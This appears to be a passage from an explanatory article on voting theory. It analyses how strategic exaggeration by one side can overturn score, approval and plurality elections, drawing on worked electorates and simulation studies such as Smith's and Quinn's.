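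Smith also cites a real poll as evidence against medians. In 2015, the Rand Paul and Ted Cruz campaigns brought hundreds of supporters to a straw poll held by the Republican Liberty Caucus, a libertarian group within the US Republican Party. On a 0–5 scale, Paul's median was 5, Cruz's was 4 and everyone else's was 0, while Paul's mean was 3.17 and Cruz's was 2.77. *Republican Liberty Caucus 2015 Biennial National Convention Straw Poll* concludes that means withstood the strategic voting and medians collapsed. But Paul won by both measures, and the means may have been less robust than this suggests. Without the 366 ballots that gave Paul or Cruz a 5 and everyone else a 0, Cruz's mean would have been 3.63 and Paul's 3.00. It is also hard to tell how many of those ballots were exaggerated rather than cast by voters who really liked only one candidate.

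Medians can also give strange results when everyone is honest. Darlington describes 99 voters using a six-point scale. Forty-nine give A a 2 and B a 1, another 49 give A a 6 and B a 5, and the last gives A a 3 and B a 4. B wins with a median of 4 to A's 3, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. A would win easily if mean scores were used instead.

### Is approval voting immune?

B's supporters can also gain influence under approval voting, just as exaggerating score voters do, if they switch from approving both candidates or neither to approving only B. Their original ballots helped neither candidate. Smith's theorem states that approval voting is "entirely immune" to one-sided strategy in this model. The argument is that approval ballots are already at the ends of the scale, so nobody can exaggerate them further, but this does not cover voters who approve both candidates or neither.

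Darlington thinks voters in a two-candidate race would avoid this mistake, because they would realise that approving both or neither has no effect. Approval voting would then be the same as majority rule. Smith's usual honest cut-off, the voter's average utility, gives the same result, because exactly one of the two candidates is always above it. The honest weight is then 1, and the claim of immunity is correct.

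Balinski and Laraki point out that a voter may approve or disapprove both candidates without being indifferent between them, a case Smith's proof doesn't consider. Suppose honest voters approve any candidate they score above 0.5. In the model, half the voters on each side then approve only their preferred candidate, a quarter approve both and a quarter approve neither, so the honest weight is 1/2. If all of B's supporters approve only B while A's supporters vote honestly, B can overturn any lead smaller than 2 to 1. For example, if 60 of 100 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B, A's supporters give A a net lead of 30 approvals, and B's supporters give B a net lead of 40.

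This is the same count that decided the median election, so approval voting with a 0.5 cut-off and median scoring have the same thresholds. Changing the result takes more exaggerators under either method than under ordinary score voting, but enough of them can still do it.

Other cut-offs make approval voting more vulnerable. If everyone uses a cut-off of c, the honest weight is 2c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5. When c is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79, the weight is less than 1/3, and exaggerators can overturn an approval election more easily than a score election. If voters' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of their scores, the honest weight is exactly 1/3. A voter who scores a candidate 0.7 then has a 70% chance of approving them, so the approval totals equal the score totals on average.

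*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) offers a comparison for plurality but does not cover approval or score voting. In its model, each voter adopts a particular ranking with some probability and otherwise picks one at random. With two candidates, that probability plays the same role as P. A group can manipulate plurality only if P is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), where m is the number of candidates. For two candidates this threshold is 0, so any lead is safe in a large electorate. The corresponding thresholds in the Quinn–Smith model are 1/3 for approval voting with a 0.5 cut-off and 1/2 for score voting.

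### When do honest voters hold back part of their vote?

The approval voter in Smith's claim compares the two candidates with each other, while the score voter judges each one separately. If score voters also compared the candidates, they would normalise their ballots, giving their preferred candidate 1 and the other 0. The honest weight would then be 1, and score voting would be as immune to one-sided exaggeration as plurality. Normalising would have the same effect in Darlington's examples, where A would win by 59 to 40 and by 551 to 448.

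With only two candidates, score voting has a problem only if voters treat the scores as grades with a fixed meaning. Some ballots encourage this, such as those used in majority judgment, which asks voters to grade each candidate in words. Balinski and Laraki object to stretching every voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, because a top score could then mean either that a voter admires the candidate or only that the voter dislikes that candidate least.

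They also publish the grades that voters gave François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy in a 2012 French poll, on a seven-grade scale from "Outstanding" to "To Reject". Hollande got the higher grade from 47% of voters and Sarkozy from 40%, and the rest graded them equally. The table shows what would happen if these grades were honest ballots, with 6 points for the top grade and 0 for the bottom, and a random sample of Sarkozy's supporters then exaggerated.

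| Rule | Honest weight of Hollande's supporters | Sarkozy supporters needed to change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 0.62 | 44% |
| Approval of "Good" or better | 0.81 | 77% |
| Approval of "Excellent" or better | 0.57 | 33% |

Converting the grades to evenly spaced points is a simplification that Balinski and Laraki reject. Even so, the honest weight under score voting is almost twice as high as in the Quinn–Smith model. That model draws a voter's two scores independently, whereas many French voters who graded one of these rivals highly rejected the other. Approval voting did better than score voting with the moderate cut-off and worse with the strict one.

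Normalising guarantees a full vote between A and B only when they are the only candidates. A voter with utilities of 8 for A and 6 for B scores them 10 and 0 in a two-candidate race. If a third candidate enters, for whom the voter has a utility of 0, the voter's normalised scores for A and B become 10 and 7.5. The voter's preference between A and B hasn't changed, but the ballot now gives A only a quarter of a vote over B.

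## When is score voting more exposed than plurality or approval?

In a race between two candidates, an honest plurality vote always carries full weight between A and B. A third candidate, C, changes this. Someone who likes C best and prefers A to B votes for C, which does nothing to help A against B. The honest weight w can therefore fall below 1 under plurality too, and the condition from the two-candidate race applies to all three rules. If B's n_B supporters all vote strategically and A's n_A supporters all vote honestly, B beats A when

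n_B > w × n_A.

This settles the election as long as no third candidate overtakes both frontrunners. The meaning of w depends on the rule. Among the voters who prefer A to B, it is:

- under plurality, the share whose favourite is A;
- under approval voting, the share who approve A but not B;
- under score voting, the average gap between their scores for A and B, as a fraction of the scale.

The rule with the lowest w is the most exposed to one-sided strategy.

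The condition assumes that B's supporters all use the obvious strategy of giving B the best possible vote and A the worst. A cleverer strategy rarely achieves more. *Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) simulated elections under eight rules and checked how often the supporters of a losing candidate could have elected that candidate while everyone else voted honestly. Under plurality, approval and score voting, the obvious strategy was enough in at least 99% of the elections in which some strategy would have worked.

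### Where do the second-choice points go?

With three candidates, the voters who prefer A to B may rank C first, second or last. Let p be the share of these voters who rank C last, and q the share who rank C first. All ballots are normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. Among these same voters, let b be the average score that those who rank C last give B, and a the average score that those who rank C first give A.

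| Ranking | Share of A's supporters | Plurality vote for A over B | Score gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | p | 1 | 1 − b |
| A, C, B | 1 − p − q | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | q | 0 | a |

Averaging over the groups gives

w(plurality) = 1 − q

w(score) = 1 − pb − q(1 − a).

Let pb be the points that B receives as a second choice from voters who prefer A, and qa the points that A receives as a second choice from the same side. When pb > qa, the score weight is lower than the plurality weight, so score voting is more exposed than plurality. It is less exposed when qa > pb.

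Approval voting follows the same formula, with b and a replaced by the share of each group who approve their second choice. If voters approve every candidate above their average utility, they approve a second choice they score above 0.5 and reject one they score below it. This in effect rounds the middle score up or down, so a rival at 0.7 gets a full approval from A's supporters and a rival at 0.3 gets none. Approval voting can therefore be more or less exposed than score voting.

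### Uncorrelated preferences

Suppose every utility is an independent draw from the same distribution. The three rankings in the table are then equally common, and second choices have the same average score whichever candidate they are, so p = q = 1/3 and a = b. The honest weight under plurality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Under score voting it is 1 − b/3 − (1 − b)/3, which is also 2/3 for any value of b. Approval voting gives 2/3 too, wherever voters put the cut-off, as long as each approves one or two of the three candidates. A is therefore safe under all three rules if it leads by more than 3 to 2.

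The rules separate when there are more candidates. Assume m candidates, with utilities spread evenly over a fixed range.

**Plurality.** Half of all voters prefer A to B, and 1/m of all voters like A best, so w = 2/m.

Under score voting, the normalised scores on a ballot are, on average, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the average gap between two of the m candidates picked at random is (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)).

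Under approval voting, a voter who approves k of m candidates distinguishes between the candidates in k(m − k) of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If there are four candidates and the voter approves those with above-average utility, they approve one candidate with probability 1/6, two with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/6. These ballots distinguish 3, 4 and 3 of the six pairs respectively, an average of 61%. For m candidates, the average share is (3m − 1)/(6(m − 1)).

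| Candidates | w under plurality | w under score voting | w under approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

With six candidates, A needs a lead of more than 3 to 1 to be safe under plurality, about 2.1 to 1 under score voting and about 1.8 to 1 under approval voting. As the number of candidates grows, the plurality weight falls towards zero, because A's supporters spread their votes over more candidates. The score weight falls only to 1/3 and the approval weight to 1/2.

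Score voting is no safer than plurality in a real election with uncorrelated preferences. In a large electorate of this kind, A has almost no lead, so any w below 1 leaves A exposed. In Green-Armytage's impartial-culture elections with three candidates and 999 voters, strategists could change the result essentially every time under all three rules.

The order reverses in small electorates. With five candidates and nine voters, strategists could change 91% of score elections, 86% of approval elections and 76% of plurality elections. The likely reason is that a plurality winner has a much higher honest weight than the table suggests. The winner usually has three or four first choices, while the average candidate has 1.8. The weights in the table matter only when something gives A a substantial lead without changing the rest of the pattern.

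### Four electorates with the same 55–45 split

Correlations can change w much more than the number of candidates does. In each of the following electorates, 55 voters prefer A to B, and 45 prefer B to A and vote strategically.

| Electorate | Utilities of the 55 for A, B, C | Utilities of the 45 for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Similar frontrunners | 10, 7, 0 | 7, 10, 0 |
| Split majority | 10, 0, 9 (30 voters) and 9, 0, 10 (25 voters) | 0, 10, 0 |
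| Polarised sides | 10, 0, 3 | 0, 10, 3 |
| Lukewarm majority | 10, 7, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |

The next table gives the winner under each rule, with the honest weight in brackets.

| Electorate | Total utility of A and B | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar frontrunners | 865 and 835 | A (1) | B (0) | B (0.3) |
| Split majority | 525 and 450 | B (0.55) | A or C (1) | A (0.95) |
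| Polarised sides | 550 and 450 | A (1) | A (1) | A (1) |
| Lukewarm majority | 550 and 835 | A (1) | B (0) | B (0.3) |

**Similar frontrunners.** Every voter likes both A and B and dislikes C. If all voters are honest, A wins the score election by 865 to 835. Each B supporter who cuts A's score from 7 to 0 reduces that lead by 7 points, so five are enough to elect B. If all 45 do it, B wins by 835 to 550. Plurality elects A by 55 to 45, because nobody has a reason to vote for C and each vote already gives full support to one frontrunner.

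Approval voting does worse than score voting here. Honest voters approve both A and B, which ties them at 100 approvals each, so a single strategist can elect B by withdrawing approval from A. An honest score ballot carries 30% of a vote between A and B, while an honest approval ballot carries none. This counts against an argument in *range voting harmful* (2024), a blog post that recommends approval voting over score voting because it would put honest and strategic voters on a more equal footing. Approval voting does so only if honest voters draw their line between the frontrunners.

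**Split majority.** A and C are nearly interchangeable, and the 55 voters who like them split 30 for A and 25 for C. B wins the plurality election with the other 45 votes, even if everyone votes honestly. Strategy can also make the majority side lose if both sides start out divided. Suppose 28 of the 45 like B best and 17 prefer a similar candidate, D. Honest plurality voting elects A by 30 votes to B's 28. If B's side unites behind B and A's side stays honest, B wins by 45 to 30.

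Score voting elects A in either case, because C's supporters give A 9 points out of 10. Approval voting leaves A and C tied at 55, well ahead of B. The tactical danger under score voting comes from inside the majority. If C's 25 supporters give A 0 instead, C wins with 520 to B's 450 and A's 300, which lowers the electorate's total utility by only 5 points. If A's 30 supporters retaliate by giving C 0, C's total drops to 250 and B wins.

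Plurality's trouble with divided majorities appears even in very simple models. Smith (2006), in *The 3-candidate left-middle-right scenario*, placed one candidate at each end of a political line and one in between, and went through all 623,700 combinations of 23 voters and a set of possible utilities. Honest plurality chose a candidate with the highest total utility in 76% of them. Tactical voting can overcome a split if voters on the divided side abandon their weaker candidate. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) reports that in Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting raised plurality's utilitarian efficiency from about 35% to as much as 95%, particularly when the candidates' utilities were highly correlated, but made very little difference under approval voting. This improvement depends on the divided side voting strategically, and if only B's supporters do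 so, the split gets worse.

**Polarised sides.** Each side gives its own frontrunner the highest possible score and the other the lowest. Honest ballots already carry full weight between A and B, so B's supporters have nothing to exaggerate under any of the three rules. A wins by 55 to 45 under plurality and approval voting, and by 550 to 450 under score voting. The third candidate gets only 165 points under score voting, all from A's side, which is too few to affect the result.

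In the **lukewarm majority** case, the 55 voters slightly prefer A, but B's supporters strongly dislike A, so B has the highest total utility. Honest score voting and approval voting both elect B, while plurality elects A.

### When honest and exaggerated ballots look the same

Once B's side exaggerates, the election with similar frontrunners produces the same score ballots as the one with a lukewarm majority. In both, 55 ballots read 10, 7, 0 and 45 read 0, 10, 0. Anyone counting them sees an intense minority but can't tell whether the intensity is real. Because the ballots are the same, a counting rule that elects A in one election must elect A in the other.

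Electing B loses 30 points of utility if the minority is bluffing, and electing A loses 285 if the minority is sincere. With these numbers, a rule that treats the ballots as sincere does better on average unless bluffing minorities are more than 9.5 times as common as sincere ones. This ratio assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to both sides.

Brams's *Comparison of Three Voting Systems* gives a five-voter version of Darlington's example, in which one extreme ballot outweighs all the mild ones on the other side. Whether that is a bad result depends on whether the extreme ballot is honest.

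In some electorates, B's supporters also can't change the outcome of a score election by exaggerating, because their honest ballots already separate A and B as far as the scale allows. Smith describes 53 voters who rank the candidates A, B, C and 47 who rank them B, C, A. On a 0–10 scale, the minority's honest normalised ballots give B a 10 and A a 0. B then wins if the majority gives B an average score above 60/53, or about 1.1, which a majority that regards B as a tolerable second choice will easily exceed. Smith doubts that people would agree on the proper winner from the rankings alone, and thinks the strength of the preferences should decide.

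### When voters agree with one another

A would have a larger lead if many voters shared the same opinion. Whether the larger lead protects A depends on how those voters rate B.

In Durand's model, a fraction θ of voters share a ranking with A first and B second, and the rest have random rankings. A is safe when θ exceeds (m − 2)/(3m − 2) under plurality, as before, and (m − 2)/(m + 1) under the Borda count. An honest score ballot with evenly spaced scores is a Borda ballot, so the second formula gives an estimate for score voting.

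Both thresholds follow from the condition n_B > w × n_A. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer B, and the other half contribute the honest weight for uncorrelated preferences, w₀. Voters with the common ranking each add some gap s in A's favour. B wins if

(1 − θ)/2 × (1 − w₀) > θ × s.

With four candidates, s is 1 under plurality but only 1/3 under score voting, because the common ballot puts B one step below A. Under approval voting, the common ballot approves both A and B, so s is 0. If the common ranking puts B last instead of second, s is 1 under every rule. The table shows how many voters must share the common ranking before A is safe from B's supporters.

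| Rule, with four candidates | Common ranking puts B second | Common ranking puts B last |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20% | 20% |
| Score | 40% | 18% |
| Approval | never safe | 16% |

When voters agree that A is best, their agreement protects A under plurality whatever they think of B. Under score and approval voting, it protects A well only if they also agree that B is bad. Plurality ignores their opinions of B, which in this situation makes the result harder to overturn.

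Two other results support the comparison between plurality and the Borda count. According to *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, in a large electorate with three candidates, a coalition can manipulate 7/24 of all possible voting situations under plurality and about half under Borda. Durand also tested the thresholds on thousands of electorates derived from Netflix film ratings and real political elections. With five candidates, the rules' order by predicted threshold closely matched their order by vulnerability to coalitions, except for two rules that are neither plurality nor Borda.

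An earlier study, *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (Durand, 2015), includes score and approval voting directly. It simulated 33 voters and five candidates, with opinions clustered more or less tightly around those of a typical voter. Tighter clusters made most rules less manipulable, but they had much less effect on approval, score and Borda voting, which remained highly manipulable even when voters had fairly similar opinions. Score voting was more manipulable than plurality in every setting compared, which excluded electorates of only three voters. Honest voters in the study approved candidates with a utility of at least zero, rather than those above their own average, the cut-off used above.

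The study also varied the typical voter's preferences. At first, this voter liked the first candidate and was indifferent among the other four. The preferences then became evenly spaced, and by the end the voter hated the last candidate and liked the other four equally. Manipulation became easier throughout. Durand explains the first half of this shift by the growing number of voters who prefer the second candidate, which raises n_B. The gap between the leading candidates also narrows, disappearing for the typical voter by the end, which would lower w under score voting.

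In another experiment, Durand divided the voters into two groups and moved their typical opinions apart. Manipulation became more common under all the rules, whereas it was impossible in the polarised electorate of the 55–45 examples. These results are compatible because Durand's two groups began with the same favourite, which gave A an enormous lead. Giving the second group a favourite of its own removed much of that lead. Polarisation raises the honest weight but may also bring n_B closer to n_A, and the net effect depends on which changes more.

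### Which pattern do actual preferences resemble?

Green-Armytage repeated the test of one-sided strategy with a spatial model and with survey data from the American National Election Studies. In presidential election years between 1968 and 2008, the survey asked people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage treated these ratings as honest utilities and simulated an election for every possible set of the rated politicians. Honest score voters normalised their ballots, and honest approval voters approved everyone above their own average. The table shows the share of elections in which the supporters of some losing candidate could have made that candidate win by voting strategically.

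| Electorate | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial model, one issue, 3 candidates | 28% | 55% | 59% |
| Spatial model, four issues, 3 candidates | 21% | 47% | 47% |
| Survey ratings, 3 candidates | 29% | 58% | 59% |
| Spatial model, four issues, 6 candidates | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Survey ratings, 6 candidates | 70% | 88% | 93% |

With three candidates, strategists could overturn score and approval elections about twice as often as plurality elections. One would expect this if the same voters often find both leading candidates acceptable, so that A's side gives second-choice points to B. The difference between the rules shrinks with six candidates, as votes scatter and plurality's honest weight falls. Approval voting protects almost no better than score voting with three candidates and slightly better with more, which also agrees with the calculated weights.

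These percentages count opportunities for strategic voting, whether or not using them would benefit the electorate. For example, the split majority counts against plurality because C's supporters could elect A by voting for A, even though that would raise total utility from 450 to 525. The test also assumes that everyone who prefers the challenger takes part and that nobody on the other side responds.

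The ranking of the rules varies by model. *Comparing the manipulability of approval, evaluative and plurality voting with trichotomous preferences* (Serais, Lepelley and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates and voters who sort them into three levels. When other voters didn't respond to the strategy, approval voting was the least manipulable, followed by plurality and then by score voting on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. When they could respond, approval voting was still the least manipulable, but score voting became less manipulable than plurality. So the evidence fairly consistently shows that score voting is more exposed than plurality to purely one-sided strategy, while approval voting's position depends on whether honest voters approve a middling candidate.

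### How much can the electorate lose?

An election that strategists can easily change may still be one in which little is at stake. Suppose every voter's utilities for A and B differ by the same fraction g of the scale, with n_A voters on one side and a smaller number n_B on the other. If B wins, the total loss is

g × (n_A − n_B).

Under score voting, with A's supporters honest and every one of B's exaggerating, w equals g. B can win only if n_B > g × n_A, which means that A's share of the voters is less than 1/(1 + g). The largest lead that B can overturn is therefore just under (1 − g)/(1 + g) of the electorate, and the average loss per voter is always less than

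g(1 − g)/(1 + g).

The loss approaches zero as g approaches 0, because the voters barely care who wins, even though B can overturn almost any lead. It also approaches zero as g approaches 1, because B can overturn only a tiny lead, even though the voters care a great deal. The loss is largest, at 0.17 of the scale, when g = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Gap between A and B (g) | Largest split B can overturn | Greatest average loss, as a fraction of the scale |
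|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91–9 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 77–23 | 0.16 |
| 0.41 | 71–29 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 59–41 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 53–47 | 0.05 |

In the electorate with similar frontrunners, g is 0.3 and the loss is 30 points among 100 voters, or 0.03 of the 10-point scale per voter. That is far below the limit for the same gap, because A led by only ten voters.

Approval voting has no such safeguard when the gap is less than half the scale. Take 99 voters with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and one strategist with 6, 10 and 0. The 99 approve both frontrunners, the strategist approves only B, and B wins by 100 to 99. The average loss is 0.39 of the scale. Score voting would elect A by 990 points to 604. If the gap is more than half the scale, honest voters approve only their preferred frontrunner, so approval voting is immune but score voting is not.

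Plurality loses nothing in either of these cases, since everyone's favourite is a frontrunner. Its worst results come from vote-splitting, which can be just as severe when the frontrunners are far apart. If two-thirds of the voters divide equally between two nearly identical candidates, a rival they all detest can win with slightly more than a third of the vote. The loss can then approach one-third of the scale, about twice the limit for score voting.

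The limit of 0.17 for score voting holds only if both sides feel equally strongly. Suppose 55 voters have utilities of 10 for A and 2 for B, 45 have 9 for A and 10 for B, and everyone has 0 for a third candidate. A's total utility is 955 and B's is 560. The honest weight is 0.8, so A's 55 supporters count as only 44 full votes against B. If all 45 of B's supporters exaggerate by scoring A at 0, B wins the score election by 560 to 550. The average loss is 0.395 of the scale, because each of A's supporters loses 8 points and each of B's supporters gains only 1.

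## What do simulations of strategic electorates find?

Simulations give conflicting results about the effect of strategy. In Smith's, every rule does worse when everyone votes strategically, but score voting stays ahead of plurality and ties with approval voting. In Quinn's, strategy often improves approval voting, while score voting can lose 12 points of voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE). Much of the difference comes from how the simulated voters decide which two candidates are the frontrunners.

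### Smith's random electorates

Smith's study from 2000 tested about 30 combinations of voting rule and voter behaviour in 144 kinds of electorate. Each electorate had 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates, and utilities generated in one of six ways. The program ran at least 666,666 elections for each kind of electorate.

All strategic voters believe that the same two candidates are the frontrunners. These are always candidates 1 and 2 in the program, whatever their utilities, so the frontrunners are no better on average than the other candidates. Strategic plurality voters choose between these two. Strategic score voters give one the top score and the other the bottom score, then go through the remaining candidates in order. They give a candidate the top score if they like that candidate more than the average of those already scored, and the bottom score otherwise. Nobody using this strategy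 gives a middle score, so strategic score voting is identical to strategic approval voting.

The table gives Smith's results for five candidates, with the regrets converted to VSE.

| Rule and behaviour | Regret, 20 voters, uncorrelated utilities | VSE, same elections | VSE, 50 voters, two political issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 0.049 | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Honest approval | 0.206 | 86.3% | 83.5% |
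| Strategic score or approval | 0.316 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Honest plurality | 0.486 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Strategic plurality | 0.915 | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 0% |

Score voting with only strategic voters did better here than plurality with only honest ones. With three candidates and uncorrelated utilities, the two were much closer, at 79.3% and 76.1%. Smith reports that score voting had the lowest regret in all 144 kinds of electorate, with both honest and strategic voters. *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes the writer William Poundstone, who drew a different lesson from the study: "Every system produced less regret when the voters were honest."

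Brams suspected that score voting would suit only well-informed voters, so Smith added random errors to voters' knowledge of their own utilities. When the errors were typically about as large as the whole range of utilities, all the rules did badly. With 200 voters and five candidates, VSE was 26.5% for honest score voting, 23.6% for honest approval and 18.7% for honest plurality. It was 21.7% for strategic score voting and 11.1% for strategic plurality. The rules ranked in the same order as before, but the gaps between them were much smaller.

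Plurality's poor result with strategic voters comes mostly from the choice of frontrunners. Its regret of 0.91522 is almost identical to the 0.91523 that Smith found for picking two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them. *Best Rank-Order Voting Systems versus Range Voting II* (Smith, 2008) calculates the limit for very large electorates with uncorrelated, normally distributed utilities. With five candidates, always electing the better of two random candidates would give a VSE of only 48.5%. Strategic plurality voters can't exceed that because they never elect any of the other three, but strategic score and approval voters can because they also vote on those three.

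The results for two issues are close to those for uncorrelated utilities, but this doesn't show that correlation is unimportant. Smith spreads voters evenly on both sides of each issue, so over a large electorate, every candidate gains about as much from voters who agree with them as they lose from voters who don't. The election is still close to a tie, even though similar candidates now appeal to the same voters. The simulations therefore rarely produce a centrist with a solid lead, who might survive one-sided strategy under one rule and lose under another.

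### What if honest and strategic voters are mixed?

Smith's 2008 study also varied the share of strategic voters, who were spread at random across the electorate. With three to nine candidates, score voting produced less regret than plurality at every mixture of honest and strategic voters. It also did better than the other rules that use rankings, including the best one Smith could construct for each mixture.

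Approval voting doesn't use rankings, so this result doesn't settle how it compares with score voting. But we can calculate how the two compare for a large electorate with three candidates and independent, normally distributed utilities. Suppose two candidates chosen at random are the frontrunners, and let r be the correlation between the gap in their votes and the gap in their total utilities. The chance that the worse of the two gets more votes is arccos(r)/π. If all voters are strategic, r is 0.80 under both methods. If all are honest, r is 0.89 under score voting and 0.85 under approval voting with a cut-off at each voter's average utility.

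| Share of voters who are strategic | Worse frontrunner ahead under score voting | Worse frontrunner ahead under approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| 100% | 20.6% | 20.6% |

Exaggerators have more influence than honest score voters in the middle row, but they support the two frontrunners in about equal numbers, so neither candidate gains much. The honest ballots still add some information about how strongly people feel. In this electorate, score voting is at least as accurate as approval voting at every mixture.

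One-sided strategy removes that balance. Critics raised this with Smith, giving the example of an election in which more Bush voters than Gore voters exaggerate. According to *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters*, he tested the idea in simulations designed to make the effect severe. Score voting still had less regret than Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting. Condorcet methods elect the candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, if there is one, while instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. The summary includes no figures and no comparison with approval voting or plurality.

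For a very large electorate with uncorrelated preferences, we can use Smith's 2008 results to fill this gap. The candidates finish almost level under honest voting, so if everyone who prefers the runner-up to the leader votes strategically and everyone else votes honestly, each of the three rules always elects its own honest runner-up. With five candidates, the honest runner-up's average advantage over a random winner is 43% of the honest winner's. One-sided strategy therefore cuts each rule's VSE to 43% of its honest value.

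| Rule, with five candidates | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic, arbitrary frontrunners | B's side strategic, true top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 94% | 77% | 40% |
| Approval | 83% | 77% | 35% |
| Plurality | 65% | 39% | 28% |

Score voting is no harder to manipulate than the other rules, but it stays ahead because its honest runner-up is usually a better candidate than theirs. With three candidates, the runner-up is no better on average than a random winner, so the voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) of all three rules falls to zero. Uncorrelated electorates are therefore poorly suited to comparing how vulnerable the rules are to strategic voting.

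### Quinn's clustered electorates

Quinn's 2017 study for the Center for Election Science uses electorates in which some candidates have a real lead. Kearns (2017), in *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, asked why the results differed so much from Smith's. Quinn replied that Smith's voter models produced either too many Condorcet cycles or almost none. Quinn's own models produced a cycle in about 2% of elections, a rate he considered realistic.

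The model builds an electorate in four steps:

1. Create a set of political issues and sort them into groups, such as economic issues and foreign policy. Opinions vary more on some issues than on others.
2. Within each group of issues, sort the voters into clusters, one voter at a time. A new voter usually joins an existing cluster, and larger clusters are more likely to attract them, but there is some chance that they start a new one. At one common setting, the tenth voter has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so.
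3. Give each cluster an average position, a spread of opinion and a level of concern about that group of issues. Clusters that care more have a narrower spread.
4. Place each voter near the average position of their cluster. Utility for a candidate falls as the distance between voter and candidate grows, and distance counts for more on issues the voter cares about.

Two people can belong to the same cluster on economics and to different ones on foreign policy, so the model produces factions without dividing the electorate into fixed parties. Similar candidates appeal to the same voters, members of a cluster agree with one another, and some clusters feel more strongly than others. When voters are honest, the Condorcet winner is also the plurality winner in almost half of the elections, so any reasonable rule should do well.

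Strategic voters in this model learn about the race from a poll. Quinn (2017) explains in *Simplified VSE graph* that the program first holds an honest election under the rule being tested. It then adds random errors whose typical size equals the spread between the candidates' results. The two leaders in this distorted poll become the frontrunners. They are usually the true top two, and if not, they usually come from the top three of the six candidates.

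Quinn tested all-honest, all-strategic, and mixed electorates. He also tested one-sided strategy, although he thought the leader's supporters would probably retaliate in practice.

Across settings, Quinn puts the VSE of score voting between 84% and 96%. Approval voting gets about 89–95% at most levels of strategy, and plurality gets around 75%. *Election Accuracy*, by the voting-reform campaign group Equal Vote, reads plurality's range from his charts as 71–86%. It describes this range as how often plurality elects the correct winner, but that is utilitarian efficiency, not VSE.

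Quinn's written summary doesn't link score voting's 84% to a particular setting, but one-sided strategy is the likeliest cause. When everyone is strategic, score and approval voters cast the same kinds of ballot, so the two rules should give similar results, and approval voting did well in that setting. If this is right, one-sided strategy lowers score voting's result by about 12 points, which is still well above plurality's typical result. It is less clear whether score voting then falls below approval voting, because "most levels" of strategy might not include the one-sided case. The summary does show that score voting did better than approval voting usually did when voters were honest, and worse under the least favourable kind of strategy.

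Quinn also counted how often strategy helped the voters who used it and how often it backfired. According to Equal Vote, strategy helped 17 times as often as it backfired under plurality, 3 times as often under score voting and 2.6 times as often under approval voting. By this measure, voters have a much stronger incentive to vote strategically under plurality than under score or approval voting, which differ little.

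### How do voters know who the frontrunners are?

In Quinn's simulations, approval voting did much better when all voters were strategic than when all were honest, and slightly better still with an even mixture of the two. When Shentrup expressed surprise, Quinn replied that strategic approval voting works much like approval voting with a runoff, because people answer the poll honestly and then use their ballots to choose between the leaders.

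Suppose a poll correctly places a Condorcet winner X in the top two with Y, and strategic voters approve whichever of the two they prefer, along with any candidate they like even more. More than half the voters prefer X to Y, so more than half approve X and fewer than half approve Y. A voter approves a third candidate Z only if they prefer Z to X, and fewer than half do, so X wins. Strategic score voters cast the same ballots, so they elect X too. If approval voters were all honest instead, many might approve both X and Y, and Y could win.

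Plurality benefits too, because informed strategy can repair a split vote, as it did in Lehtinen's simulations.

None of this works if the frontrunners are chosen at random, because the better of two arbitrary candidates may still be a poor choice. Quinn called Smith's use of arbitrary frontrunners a start, but wrong. Smith defended it with examples from American politics. He argued that Donald Trump became a frontrunner in the 2016 Republican primaries because he was famous and stood out from his rivals, and Jeb Bush because of his name and his money. In lower-level elections, a party's nomination can make someone a frontrunner on the first day. Smith added that frontrunners tend to remain frontrunners, since voters see no point in supporting anyone else.

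Quinn thought Trump's fame had made voters take him seriously, but that they had then either preferred him to the alternatives or not. An honest poll with errors therefore seemed to Quinn a reasonable approximation. Smith accepted the approach in principle, noting that it becomes the same as his own if the errors are large enough, and that some finite amount of error must be more realistic. But he doubted that anyone could choose the right amount, or add errors to different kinds of ballot in a way that was fair to every voting rule.

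The two programs are therefore more alike than their results make them look. Strategy often helps in Quinn's because voters know quite a lot about which candidates can win, and it hurts in Smith's because voters know nothing useful. Under score voting, though, one-sided strategy is still a danger when voters are well informed, because B's supporters can use an accurate poll to defeat A.

An independent simulation supports Quinn on the value of polls. *Should I vote for an independent candidate?* describes 100,000 elections with 1,000 voters each, in which a primary reduced seven candidates to four. Voters and candidates had positions on two issues. Strategic voters looked at the top two finishers in an honest election under the same rule. Plurality voters then chose between those two, while score voters made sure their scores for the two were at least three quarters of the scale apart. Strategy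 more than halved plurality's distance from a perfect result and also improved approval and score voting. The author, who had expected honesty to work better, sided with Quinn over Smith. But all the voters were strategic in the same way, so the simulation doesn't test a contest between an honest side and a strategic one.

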